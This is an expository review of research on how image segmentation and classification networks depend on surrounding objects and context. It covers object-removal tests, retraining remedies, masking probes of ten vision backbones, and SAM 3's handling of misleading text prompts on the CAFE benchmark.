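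As a second, partial check, the researchers flipped the car's outline from left to right and inpainted that area instead, which left the car in place and put a hole of the same shape elsewhere. The network's labels hardly changed. The flipped hole is at the same height, so it may also fall on road or sidewalk, which makes it a fairly demanding control. But the researchers showed only two photographs, one with a car and one with a sign. A count over the whole test set would have been far more useful. The 22% would be convincing if flipped holes changed the sidewalk's IoU in 2% of images, but not if they changed it in 15%, because most of the effect would then come from the editing. Repeating the test with a second inpainting model would also help.

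The study also compared 407 unedited test photographs, 258 with cars and 149 without. The road's IoU was 0.86 in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without, and the sidewalk's was 0.67 and 0.40. Inpainting cannot explain these large gaps.

However, the photographs without cars may simply be harder to segment. They may show country lanes, footpaths through a park or pedestrian squares, where the border between road and sidewalk is unclear even to a person. They may also contain less sidewalk, and twenty wrong pixels lower the IoU of a small sidewalk much more than that of a large one.

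Both kinds of evidence suggest that cars help the network tell road from sidewalk. The main reason to believe this is that the two methods have different weaknesses. Erasing cars from a photograph keeps the street the same but adds editing traces. Comparing ordinary photographs avoids those traces, but the streets differ. Neither method reliably measures the size of the effect, and even a network that used cars sensibly would show some effect.

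### Retraining on pictures with objects missing

If the network learned to use cars because they were nearly always there, then training it on streets with the cars erased might teach it to manage without them. Shetty and colleagues tried this first on the classifier, in two ways. In the simpler one, they erased a random object from each picture, deleted its label, and trained as usual on the original and edited pictures together. In the other, they added a penalty for every violation:

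$$L_h(I) = \sum_i \max\left[0,\; S_i(I - i) - \min_{j \neq i} S_i(I - j)\right]$$

This is a hinge loss, which is zero when the scores are in the right order and grows with the size of the error when they are not. For the keyboard picture, if erasing the monitors gives the minimum, the penalty is 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68. According to Shetty and colleagues' conference poster, the scores after retraining were 3.40 with the monitors erased and 1.39 with the keyboard erased, so the order is right and the penalty is zero. But a score of 1.39 is still a probability of 80% for a keyboard that isn't there. The penalty only compares the two scores, so it can be zero even when one of them is wrong. In a picture with a fork, the order was also right after retraining, but the probability of the fork, which was present, fell from 11% to 2%.

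The table compares the three classifiers. UnRel is a collection of photographs of objects in odd situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. The accuracy figures are mean average precision.

| Classifier | All COCO test photographs | Photographs with one kind of object | UnRel | Worst-case violations | Average-case violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 34% | 24% |
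| Random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 32% | 22% |
| Removal with hinge loss | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 25% | 14% |

Random removal brought the larger gain on real photographs of objects out of context, yet it hardly reduced the violations. The hinge loss cut the violations much more, which is unsurprising since it penalises them directly, and gained less on the real photographs. So the violation rate is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do in unusual surroundings. (When the researchers trained only on pictures with at least two kinds of object, the hinge loss did slightly better on UnRel, 0.51 against 0.49, so the ranking isn't firm either.)

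For segmentation, they had to choose which object to erase from each training picture. They tried three rules:

- random choice, with the same chance for every object in the picture
- choice by size, with a chance inversely proportional to area, so that a sign covering 2% of the picture is ten times as likely to go as a sofa covering 20%
- "hard negative" choice, which mostly erases the categories that the network already labels well and leaves it the difficult ones

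The researchers considered two ways to treat the filled-in pixels where an object had been erased. One is to ignore those pixels during training. The other, which they call the negative loss, penalises the network for still labelling those pixels as the erased object.

| Training of UPerNet | Filled pixels | Mean IoU on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.377 |
| Random choice | ignored | 0.320 |
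| Choice by size | ignored | 0.379 |
| Hard negative choice | ignored | 0.375 |
| Choice by size | negative loss | 0.377 |
| Hard negative choice | negative loss | 0.385 |

Choosing which objects to remove at random lowered the overall score by nearly six points. The researchers attribute the drop to removing large objects such as beds, sofas and mountains, which leaves holes that the inpainting network can't fill well. The other selection rules barely changed the overall score, and the best one raised it slightly. The researchers report a single figure for each setting, so differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance.

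Two further training runs tested parts of the method separately. Ignoring an object's pixels without erasing the object gave 0.354, so hiding labels lowers the score by itself, and training on the edited images more than offsets the loss. Erasing objects without filling the holes gave 0.375, compared with 0.379 with inpainting, so realistic filling apparently matters little for training, however much it matters for testing.

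The best retrained network was less sensitive to removals. Erasing cars now affected the sidewalk in 14% of images instead of 22%, and no single removal affected the road in more than 9%, down from 21%. These figures flatter the method, because the researchers tested the network with the same kind of edit that they had trained it on. The ordinary photographs are a fairer test:

| Ordinary test photographs | Road, original | Road, retrained | Sidewalk, original | Sidewalk, retrained |
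|---|---|---|---|---|
| 258 with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 149 without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| All 407 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Training the same network design on the original photographs and edited copies of them raised its sidewalk score on streets without cars from 0.40 to 0.46, and its road score from 0.68 to 0.72. On streets with cars, the road score stayed at 0.86 and the sidewalk score fell two points. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the original network relied on cars too much. The new network did about as well on streets with cars, so most of the original's extra reliance on them had not improved its accuracy.

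The road's sensitivity to removals fell by more than half, but the gap between streets with and without cars shrank only from 0.18 to 0.14. Streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, or the network may have learned to handle erased cars better than cars that were never there, or both.

A smaller experiment makes it harder to judge how much accuracy networks lose when trained with removals. The researchers trained networks on just three categories (car, road and sidewalk), using about 5,000 photographs. Retraining with removals lowered the mean IoU from 0.774 to 0.742. Without the roughly 1,700 photographs that contained only one of the three, the ordinary network dropped to 0.680 but the one trained with removals rose to 0.82. It is strange for a network to gain eight points from losing a third of its original photographs, which suggests that results in this small setting varied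 a good deal between training runs.

### Other ways to weaken the link

Erasing objects at random is a crude method. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) count how it changes the training set. Their main example is a classifier that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. The table applies their count to 200 pictures in which rackets and people usually appear together. It also includes their own method, which erases or pastes in objects until the presence of a racket is independent of the presence of a person.

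| Pictures containing | Original | With random removal | With balanced editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

Before any editing, 90% of the pictures with a person contain a racket, compared with 10% of those without a person. After random removal, the figures are 62% and 33%. The presence of a person still helps predict a racket, so the classifier can still improve its training performance by using it. Only balanced editing brings both figures to 50%.

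Random removal can also create a new clue. Suppose a person and a racket seldom appear together, so that 10 pictures contain both, 90 only a racket, 90 only a person and 10 neither. Randomly erasing one of the two from every picture that contains either produces 190 edited pictures, of which only about five still contain a racket. A classifier could learn that traces of editing mean "no racket". Plumb and colleagues try to prevent this by making edited pictures equally likely to contain the object or not, but their method does not achieve this balance when the objects seldom appear together.

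Their gains on the full COCO collection were modest. Average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on a test weighted so that the companion object did not help, and from 38.9% to 41.3% on UnRel. They also found dependencies that co-occurrence alone would not predict. Erasing sheep often changed the classifier's answer about birds, although birds and sheep are almost uncorrelated in COCO.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, changed how the classifier learns rather than editing the pictures. COCO has 2,209 training photographs of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. Their better method splits the classifier's final features into two halves. When skis appear without a person, only the first half is trained on the picture, and a constant replaces the second. When skis and a person appear together, both halves are trained. The first half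 should come to represent the skis themselves, while the second can also represent the person.

For the 20 categories most dependent on a companion, splitting the features raised average precision without the companion from 24.5% to 28.8% and barely changed it with the companion (66.2% to 66.0%). Giving the rare photographs ten times the weight raised average precision without the companion to 30.4%, but cut it to 60.8% with the companion. Split features largely avoid this loss because they keep context available where it helps.

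Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method from scratch and got much the same result on these photographs, with a rise from 23.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared on a collection of animal pictures. They also found that the split brings no benefit unless the rare photographs get extra weight too. By their count, the test set has only nine photographs of skis without a person, so the 24.2-point gain that Singh and colleagues report for skis rests on thin evidence.

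Results on UnRel vary even more. Singh and colleagues report a rise from 42.0% to 52.1% on three categories, and Kim and colleagues report a rise from 43.0% to 49.9%. Plumb and colleagues, using a smaller network and different categories, found that splitting the features raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.6%. Training can evidently reduce reliance on co-occurring objects, but a large gain in one paper is weak evidence that there will be a large gain elsewhere.

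### Newer networks

Repeats of the removal test on newer segmentation networks are hard to find and may not exist. The 21% and 22% figures come from a 2018 network that is far less accurate than current systems. Related tests suggest that newer networks still have the problem, though each test differs from the original in an important way.

Schiele returned to the subject in *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors and classifiers but no segmentation networks. Using COCO photographs, the study compared each model's accuracy on objects in typical combinations with its accuracy on the same kinds of object in unusual ones. Accuracy was 5.4 to 11.0 points lower in the unusual combinations. More training data did not reliably narrow the gap, which was 9.5 points for a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned pictures and 11.0 for a similar one trained on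 two billion. As with the streets without cars, the photographs of unusual combinations may be harder in other ways.

To control for that, the researchers generated realistic scenes containing objects that never appear together in the COCO training photographs. People correctly named the main object in 97.3% of these scenes, compared with 98.3% when it appeared alone. A classifier built on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. Training it on pictures with extra objects pasted in raised the lower figure to 96.0%, and choosing unlikely objects to paste and adding a few generated scenes raised it to 97.0%. Pasting helped much less on real photographs, where it reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 4.1, or 3.9 with the unlikely objects. In the 2019 test, retraining similarly improved results on edited pictures more than on ordinary street scenes.

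*ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, gives one score for the altered object and another for all the objects in the picture, because an average over all of them can hide a large effect on one.

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) ran the closest more recent test of segmentation itself. They trained networks to outline birds and label them as landbirds or waterbirds. In one training set, the two kinds appeared equally often on land and on water. In the other, 95% of the birds were in their usual habitat. They then tested both networks on an even mixture and counted flips, which are pixels that a network correctly identified as part of a bird but labeled as the wrong kind.

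With a convolutional backbone, flips rose from 5.7% of bird pixels after balanced training to 12.6% after lopsided training. With a transformer backbone, they rose from 6.1% to 10.0%. The share of bird pixels that the networks missed altogether grew much less, from 2.6% to 4.0% with the convolutional backbone and from 2.4% to 2.9% with the transformer. The networks mostly still found the bird, but the background influenced what they called it. This is the same kind of error as calling a clearly visible road a sidewalk.

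The researchers created the 95% link themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such errors occur after ordinary training. It does show that a transformer backbone doesn't protect against them when the training pictures are lopsided. Altering only the backgrounds during training, a method similar to the 2019 remedy, lowered flips from 12.6% to 11.7% with the convolutional backbone and left them at 10.0% with the transformer.

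## Hiding everything except the object: a 2026 test of ten networks

If a backbone's features at an object's location contain information about its surroundings, a segmentation network's label for the object can depend on those surroundings. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured how much the features of ten widely used backbones depend on surroundings. They used each backbone's features to search other photographs for objects of the same category, and counted how many more searches failed when they hid everything except the object. They did not test segmentation itself.

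### Masking the picture or masking the features

To get features for a single object, researchers can apply the object's outline before or after the network runs. Input masking replaces the background pixels beforehand, usually with grey. Mask pooling runs the network on the whole image, then averages only the features at the object's location. Used alone, mask pooling still includes information from the background, because attention and wide receptive fields have already mixed features from different locations.

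An earlier experiment shows how much it matters whether the background is removed before or after the network runs. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for 200 bird species on top of frozen backbones, then tested them on the same species pasted onto new backgrounds. With a DINOv2 transformer, accuracy was 76.6% both without a mask and when they pooled only the bird's features, but 86.9% when they hid the background before running the network. With a convolutional network, accuracy was 66.0% without a mask, 78.0% with pooling and 80.1% with input masking. Pooling alone achieved most of the gain there, presumably because less background information had spread into the bird's features.

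Meivar and Avidan's test, the Keyhole Aperture Probe, uses both kinds of mask. Let $M_O$ be the object's outline and $M_d$ the same outline widened by $d$ pixels. The network receives the picture

$$\tilde{I}_d(p) = \begin{cases} I(p) & \text{if pixel } p \text{ is inside } M_d \\ \text{grey} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the probe averages the features inside $M_O$, whatever the value of $d$. The visible border grows from 0 to 50 pixels in steps, and the last test uses the full image. The object's pixels and the region averaged never change, so any change in the result must come from outside the object.

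The averaged features then serve as a query for searching about 845,000 objects from COCO, whose features were computed from unedited photographs. There are about 3,200 queries, 40 from each of 80 categories. A search succeeds if the most similar object in any other photograph belongs to the same category, which a random pick would achieve about once in 80 tries. Similarity is measured as cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of features that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In a DINOv2-G search for a donut, the best match was wrong when only the donut was visible, then became a cake as the visible area grew, and finally another donut.

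Meivar and Avidan summarise each network by its retention:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{success rate with only the object visible}}{\text{success rate with the full image}}$$

DINOv2-G succeeded in 59.3% of searches with only the object visible and 88.2% with the full image, so its retention is 59.3/88.2, or 67%.

### The ten networks compared

| Backbone | Trained on | Input width (pixels) | Object only | Full image | Retention, COCO | Retention, ADE20K |
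|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | unlabelled images | 518 | 59.3% | 88.2% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt-L | labelled images | 384 | 45.0% | 68.2% | 66% | 68% |
| DINOv3-L | unlabelled images | 256 | 47.8% | 79.8% | 60% | 62% |
| ViT-L | labelled images | 384 | 44.2% | 75.1% | 59% | 60% |
| MAE | filling in hidden patches | 224 | 13.7% | 24.1% | 57% | 62% |
| SigLIP2-512 | captioned images | 512 | 47.1% | 85.8% | 55% | 50% |
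| SigLIP2-L | captioned images | 384 | 40.7% | 81.2% | 50% | 50% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | captioned images | 224 | 37.0% | 76.7% | 48% | 53% |
| DINO (small) | unlabelled images | 224 | 18.0% | 56.0% | 32% | 25% |
| EVA-02-MIM | filling in hidden patches | 224 | 18.5% | 66.3% | 28% | 25% |

Hiding an object's surroundings broke 4 to 52 times as many searches as it fixed, depending on the network. Shown alone, a bench matched an airplane, scissors matched a cell phone, and a toaster matched a remote control. Leaving a thin border visible around the object hardly helped. In one count, 987 searches broke with no border and 984 with a five-pixel border, which is narrower than a single patch.

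The networks ranked in much the same order on ADE20K, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). The ratio can mislead when a network has little accuracy to lose. MAE's ratio of 57% puts it in the middle of the table, although it has the lowest success rate in both conditions, and Meivar and Avidan warn that this ratio is unreliable. MAE ranks last by average success over all the border widths.

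ConvNeXt-L, the only convolutional network of the ten, retained 66% of its full-image score, against 59% for ViT-L, a transformer that also learned from labelled photographs. In a smaller pair matched in size, resolution and training data, the convolutional network retained 56.2% and the transformer 48.9%. The convolutional networks also lost performance without the surroundings, so context can enter an object's features without self-attention. ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L did about equally well with the object alone, and ConvNeXt-L has the higher ratio because it did worse on full images. The ratios therefore don't show that convolutional networks cope better without context. On ADE20K, ViT-L did better with the object alone, at 34.4% against 31.6%.

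Other differences between the networks make the ranking hard to interpret. The three with the lowest retention all receive images only 224 pixels wide. Meivar and Avidan attribute the gap between the two SigLIP2 models to resolution, because a finer grid gives a small object more patches. But the two models they list also differ in size, and both retained 50% on ADE20K.

### Small objects lose most

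Object size matters more than the choice of network. Meivar and Avidan divided the queries into thirds by object area. Averaged over the ten networks, retention was 20% for the smallest objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest. For DINOv2-G, the figures were 30%, 67% and 98%, so the best network hardly needed context for large objects.

A good predictor would do some of this, as with the computer mouse in the 2019 test. But the smaller the object, the more of the picture is grey, so small objects also appear in the strangest pictures.

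The probe also leaves the object at its original size, so a distant frisbee stays tiny in the grey frame. Many systems would enlarge it first. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) greyed out the background, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged the result. On pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, where backgrounds can mislead, CLIP's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 83.6% to 96.0%. On ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds, it rose from 91.9% to 95.2%.

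These scores are best cases, because the method used the correct label to decide which of several outlined regions was the object. With a rule that didn't use the label, the scores were 86.8% and 88.6%, and the second is lower than the score with no mask. Still, hiding a misleading background can clearly help when the object is large enough to recognise.

### Why a hidden background still affects the features

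Meivar and Avidan propose that the network treats the grey area as a real background. The probe leaves the grey patches out of its average, but the object's patches receive information from them through attention, so the object's features come to resemble those of things photographed against plain backgrounds. A third of all failed searches returned a kite, which supports this explanation because kites are usually in the sky and so have some of the plainest backgrounds in COCO.

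They also compared DINOv2-G's features for each object with the average features of three groups. The table shows the cosine similarities for the searches that went wrong because the context was hidden.

| Similarity to | Full image | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| Objects of the same category | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Objects on plain backgrounds | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Objects on cluttered backgrounds | 0.40 | 0.28 |

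When only the object is visible, its features are more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category. But the similarity to plain-background objects also fell, from 0.40 to 0.31. The features moved away from all three groups, though least from the plain one. The drop in similarity to the same category is unsurprising, because these searches were selected for having failed. The small difference between similarity to objects on plain backgrounds (0.31) and on cluttered ones (0.28) supports the explanation. That difference had the same sign in all ten networks, and together with the kites it makes the explanation plausible.

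Information also travels from the object to the background. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that in a transformer trained on ImageNet, background patches matched the network's summary of the whole image more closely than the object's patches did. Yet masking the best-matching patches did not lower accuracy, even when they covered more than half of the picture. A network can evidently mix object and background information thoroughly without its final answer depending much on the background, at least in ImageNet photographs, where the object is usually large.

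### How much of the loss is due to strange pictures

A search with a masked query can fail because the object's surroundings are missing, or because the query contains a large grey area of a kind that no photograph in the database has. Meivar and Avidan chose this mismatch deliberately, because it occurs when someone masks a query and searches an ordinary collection. They present retention as a measure of how much masking harms such a search, and do not claim that the networks are unable to represent an isolated object.

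The bird experiment of 2023 gives an idea of how large the mismatch can be. With a frozen convolutional backbone, a classifier trained on full photographs scored 88.0% on full photographs and 77.5% on masked ones. A classifier trained on masked photographs scored 85.7% on masked ones. So Aniraj and colleagues recovered nearly four-fifths of the loss without altering the backbone, just by making the training pictures match the test pictures. With the DINOv2 transformer, masking at test time cost only 1.5 points to begin with, and matched training more than made up for it. (Telling one bird species from another depends less on the background than telling a frisbee from a cake, so the share could be smaller in COCO.)

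The same problem affects segmentation systems that cut out each region and use CLIP to classify it. In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP perfect outlines on ADE20K, and the mean IoU was only 20.1%. They blamed the blank areas, which CLIP was not trained on. Replacing the blank patches with learned values improved the results considerably without changing CLIP's weights.

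Meivar and Avidan also tried replacing the grey fill with black, a blurred copy of the background, or the background's own pixels in random order. The ranking of the networks barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, so it is fairly trustworthy. The percentages are less trustworthy because they vary more with the fill. DINOv2-G retained 67% with grey, 76% with blur and 63% with shuffled pixels. The researchers attribute the higher figure with blur to the rough layout of the scene, which is still visible.

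They also replaced the search with a simple classifier trained on the features. DINOv2-G's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 60.5%, so it retained 66%, and the ranking again largely held. The result therefore doesn't depend on searching by similarity. But the classifier had learned from features of full images, so the mismatch remained. They could have trained it on masked pictures, or removed the background patches from the transformers' input, which *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* recommends, but they report neither test.

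In their best check, they pasted each object into a randomly chosen photograph instead of surrounding it with artificial grey. They then searched for it in INSTRE, a collection of 27,293 pictures in which the task is to find the same particular object, such as one specific toy. All ten networks did worse than with the original surroundings, retaining 60% to 94% of their original performance, and for eight of them the loss was at least as large as with grey. Replacing the surroundings can therefore lower performance even without an unnatural grey area.

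As with the ImageNet-9 composites, however, a random new background can supply false clues, and pasting leaves edges. One useful control is to paste the object into another scene of the same kind. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) did this with birds. Swapping a land background for water, or the reverse, changed the score of one CLIP model 1.67 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type. For SigLIP, a similar model, the ratio was 1.39. A swap within the same type therefore had 60% to 72% of the effect of a change of type. Much of the sensitivity to a new background may have little to do with the kind of scene it shows.

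### When the surroundings are no longer a clue

Some of the loss at the category level occurs because hiding an object's surroundings removes evidence about its category. Meivar and Avidan acknowledge this, so they repeated the probe on ILIAS, another collection for finding particular objects. ILIAS shows the same object in different places, so the surroundings give much less evidence about which object it is.

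DINOv2-G retained 98% on ILIAS, compared with 67% on COCO. DINOv3-L retained 90%, ViT-L 86% and ConvNeXt-L 85%, while EVA-02-MIM retained only 36% and the small DINO model 20%. The networks ranked in nearly the same order as on COCO, but the better ones lost far less. The grey fill was the same, so DINOv2-G evidently can ignore a grey background when the object is distinctive enough. The two collections also differ in the size and sharpness of their objects, so the loss of scene evidence probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

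Tests on generated pictures gave a similar result. In the scenes that Gairola and colleagues made, a classifier built on DINOv3 scored about 92 out of 100 when the object was alone in a simple but realistic setting. It scored 88.6 with four typical companions and 48.0 with four unusual ones. Removing the typical companions did no harm, but replacing them with unusual ones lowered the score by about 40 points. These objects were fully visible and easy to see, unlike many in COCO. Even so, the Keyhole results are not evidence that a modern backbone can't recognise an object by itself.

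In chatbots that accept pictures, hiding the scene can change an object's features a good deal and make the answers either better or worse. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested two of them on 2,392 objects, each shown once in the full scene and once on grey. The average cosine similarity between the two versions' features at the object's location was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. When the models had to pick the object's name from eight options, removing the scene lowered InternVL's accuracy from 91% to 76% but raised LLaVA's from 62% to 71%. LLaVA improved even though the test favoured the full scene. The seven wrong options were typical of other kinds of scene, so a model that recognised a bathroom could guess the answer without looking at the object.

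### Training the features to change less

Meivar and Avidan also tried to reduce the dependence. They added a small adapter to three of the transformers, with less than 0.4% as many parameters as the backbone, and trained only the adapter, on 25,000 COCO photographs. For each photograph, the original network (the teacher) saw the object with a wide border and the adapted network (the student) saw it with a narrower one. The hidden area was grey, black, blurred or noisy at random. Let $s_i$ be the student's features for picture $i$ and $t_j$ the teacher's features for picture $j$ in the same batch of 16. The penalty is

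$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_i \cdot t_i / 0.07)}{\sum_j \exp(s_i \cdot t_j / 0.07)}$$

It is small when the student's features for a picture are much closer to the teacher's features for that picture than to those for the other 15.

To check that the borders mattered, they trained a second adapter the same way but replaced the wide and narrow borders with ordinary variations of the whole picture (crops, flips and colour changes). The table gives retention on a separate set of COCO photographs, then the change in success rate, in points, for searches with unedited pictures.

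| Backbone | Retention on COCO, before and after | INSTRE, control | INSTRE, border training | ILIAS, control | ILIAS, border training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 60.2% → 64.1% | −1.1 | +2.9 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| SigLIP2-L | 46.0% → 50.5% | −2.3 | +0.6 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| EVA-02-MIM | 27.8% → 43.6% | +3.6 | +8.6 | +6.1 | +19.3 |

The rise in retention is weak evidence, because the adapter trained on the same kind of masked picture as the test used, as did the retrained networks in 2019. The searches with unedited pictures are more persuasive. On INSTRE, border training improved all three networks and beat the control each time. The gains were 3.6 to 11.9 points in mean average precision, which measures the quality of the whole list of results, not just the top one. On ILIAS, only EVA-02-MIM clearly improved, and the changes for the other two were within the margin of error. EVA-02-MIM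 started with the lowest retention of the ten, so it had the most room to improve.

The control shows that extra training of this type isn't enough by itself to produce the same gain. But the control pictures had no hidden areas, so the comparison doesn't establish that the object's outline matters. An adapter trained with random patches covered might have gained as much.

It is also unclear what the adapter learned. The penalty is lower when the student's features from the narrow view are closer to the teacher's features from the wide one. The student could achieve this by ignoring the surroundings, or by guessing them from the object, for example by adding "kitchen" to the features of every toaster. Networks can make such guesses. In the experiment by Vilas and colleagues, models that saw only one object on grey chose the right scene out of eight in 53% to 59% of cases. The adapted features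 may therefore depend less on seeing the context but still contain just as much information about it.

### Models built to keep objects apart

Slot-based models are designed to solve this problem. They divide an image's features among a small set of vectors, called slots, and are trained so that each slot accounts for one object. Meivar and Avidan tested one such model, FT-DINOSAUR, by using the slot that best covered each object instead of averaging inside the outline. Retention rose from 33.0% to 42.5%, but only because success with the full image fell by 11.5 points. Success with the object alone was the same for both methods, so the slots used less context without representing the object any better. These figures imply success rates of roughly 51% for averaging and 40% for slots with the full image, and about 17% for both with only the object visible.

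A stricter approach is to block the flow of information inside the network. In their two-stage model, Aniraj and colleagues add minus infinity to the attention score of every pair of patches that includes a background patch, so the weight after the softmax is exactly zero. The second stage therefore receives no information from the background, and there is no greyed-out region to affect its prediction. On the 200 bird species with swapped backgrounds, this model scored 86.1%, compared with 76.0% for a version without the second stage, which pooled features after the network had mixed information from across the whole image. The two-stage model learned to locate the birds using only species labels, without human-drawn outlines.

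## Segmentation from text prompts in misleading surroundings

The networks in the 2019 test choose every label from a fixed list. In promptable segmentation, a user instead types a short phrase, and the model outlines whatever in the picture fits it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's system of this type. Given "yellow school bus", the system should return a separate outline for each yellow school bus in the photograph, and nothing if there isn't one.

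The hard part for SAM 3 is returning nothing when the requested object is absent. A fixed-category network compares its categories at every pixel, so it can choose "teddy bear" over "polar bear" even if neither score is high. SAM 3 receives one phrase at a time and has no other phrase to compare it with. If a user asks for a polar bear and the picture contains only a teddy bear, the model has to reject the teddy bear as too poor a match. SAM 3 can also accept both phrases for the same object, which a network with one label per pixel can't do.

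### How SAM 3 decides whether something is there

SAM 3 handles "whether" and "where" separately. One part of the model estimates the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image, which is the presence score. Other parts propose outlines and score each one on the assumption that the phrase does apply somewhere. The final score of outline $i$ is the product:

$$P(i \text{ matches}) = P(i \text{ matches} \mid \text{phrase applies somewhere}) \times P(\text{phrase applies somewhere})$$

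SAM 3 multiplies each outline's score by a presence score and returns the outlines for which the product is at least 0.5. If the best outline scores 0.9 but the presence score is 0.4, the product is 0.36 and SAM 3 returns no outlines.

Carion and colleagues separated recognising an object from tracing it because recognition often requires clues from the whole image, while tracing relies on local detail. SAM 3 is therefore designed to use context for recognition, the step that misleading surroundings could disrupt.

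However, SAM 3 is trained to reject phrases that don't apply to an image. Its main training set has 146 million image-phrase pairs, and in 88.5% of them the phrase doesn't apply. Many of these are "hard negatives", which are wrong but plausible phrases, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese cat. The researchers kept a hard negative only if an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly accepted it. In small training runs, going from no hard negatives to 30 per image raised the model's score for recognising whether a phrase applies from 0.44 to 0.68, while the quality of its outlines hardly changed. In a different set of runs, adding the separate presence part raised the same score only from 0.77 to 0.82.

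This presence-recognition score is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the model's yes-or-no answers and the correct ones. It is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, and negative if the model tends to get them backwards. Let $t$ be the share of valid phrases that the model accepts and $f$ the share of invalid ones. With equal numbers of each, the score is

$$\frac{t - f}{\sqrt{(t + f)(2 - t - f)}}$$

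A model that accepts 90% of valid phrases and 10% of invalid ones scores 0.8.

On ordinary photographs, SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94. The human score overstates how well people usually agree, because when three people had annotated a phrase, it compares only the two who agreed most. On a subset where every phrase had three annotations, choosing the pair that agreed most gave 0.99, while choosing a pair at random gave 0.87. Even trained annotators disagree about whether a phrase applies, for example whether a certain car is a Jeep.

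### A teddy bear in the snow

In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models accept a wrong phrase when something in the picture suggests it. Their benchmark, CAFE, has 2,146 edited photographs, each with a phrase that fits the edited object and a misleading one.

| What the edit changes | Pictures | Example | Valid phrase | Misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
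| Surface | 1,111 | Suitcase with a giraffe's markings | suitcase | giraffe |
| Surroundings | 593 | Teddy bear in a snowy scene | teddy bear | polar bear |
| Material | 442 | Airplane turned into a cloud of the same shape | cloud | real airplane |

SAM 3 outlined the teddy bear when prompted with "teddy bear", but also, with high confidence, when prompted with "polar bear". The false-positive rate is the share of misleading phrases for which a model returns any outline above its confidence threshold. The table gives this rate for the 593 pictures with changed surroundings. The paper doesn't report how many valid phrases each model accepted, but readers can calculate it from the other two columns using the formula above.

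| Model | Misleading phrases accepted | Presence-recognition score | Valid phrases accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeeD | 4.7% | 0.622 | 64% |
| SAM 3 | 7.9% | 0.857 | 94% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 25.5% | 0.702 | 94% |
| YOLO-World | 70.5% | 0.362 | 97% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 98.1% | 0.097 | over 99% |

The teddy bear example is not typical of SAM 3, which rejected the misleading phrase in more than nine pictures out of ten. OpenSeeD has a lower false-positive rate, but only because it rejects many phrases of every kind, including a third of the valid ones.

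Grounded SAM 2 does the opposite and accepts nearly any phrase, so we can learn little about snow from its 98.1%. Its first model, Grounding DINO, draws a box around whatever best fits the phrase, and its second, SAM 2, outlines the contents of the box. It also accepted 90.5% of the misleading phrases when only the surface had changed. Carion and colleagues tested a smaller version of Grounding DINO on ordinary photographs, where its presence-recognition score was just 0.15.

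The cause of YOLO-World's false positives is harder to settle because CAFE has no results for the photographs before editing. The model might also have accepted "polar bear" for the same teddy bear on a sofa. The new surroundings could therefore have added anywhere from 0 to 70.5 points to its false-positive rate. This gap in the evidence matters much less for SAM 3, because its false-positive rate is only 7.9% and the surroundings can't have added more than that.

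Scores on ordinary photographs are a rough substitute for the missing comparison. SAM 3 scored 0.82 on these and 0.857 with changed surroundings, and OWLv2 scored 0.57 and 0.702, so neither did worse when the surroundings changed. But the two tests use different phrases, and the share of invalid phrases, which affects the score, also differs.

CAFE's pictures were also heavily filtered. Google's Gemini 3 wrote the editing instructions, and an image generator used them to produce 48,423 edits. Human annotators discarded the poor ones, and a picture was kept only if at least two of three reviewers approved it, which left 4.4%. The reviewers wanted objects that people could still identify with confidence. Context helps most with small or unclear objects, such as the computer mouse in the 2019 test, so this selection probably makes SAM 3 look less dependent on context than it is in cluttered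 photographs. CAFE also edits only one object per picture and has no crowded scenes with several objects.

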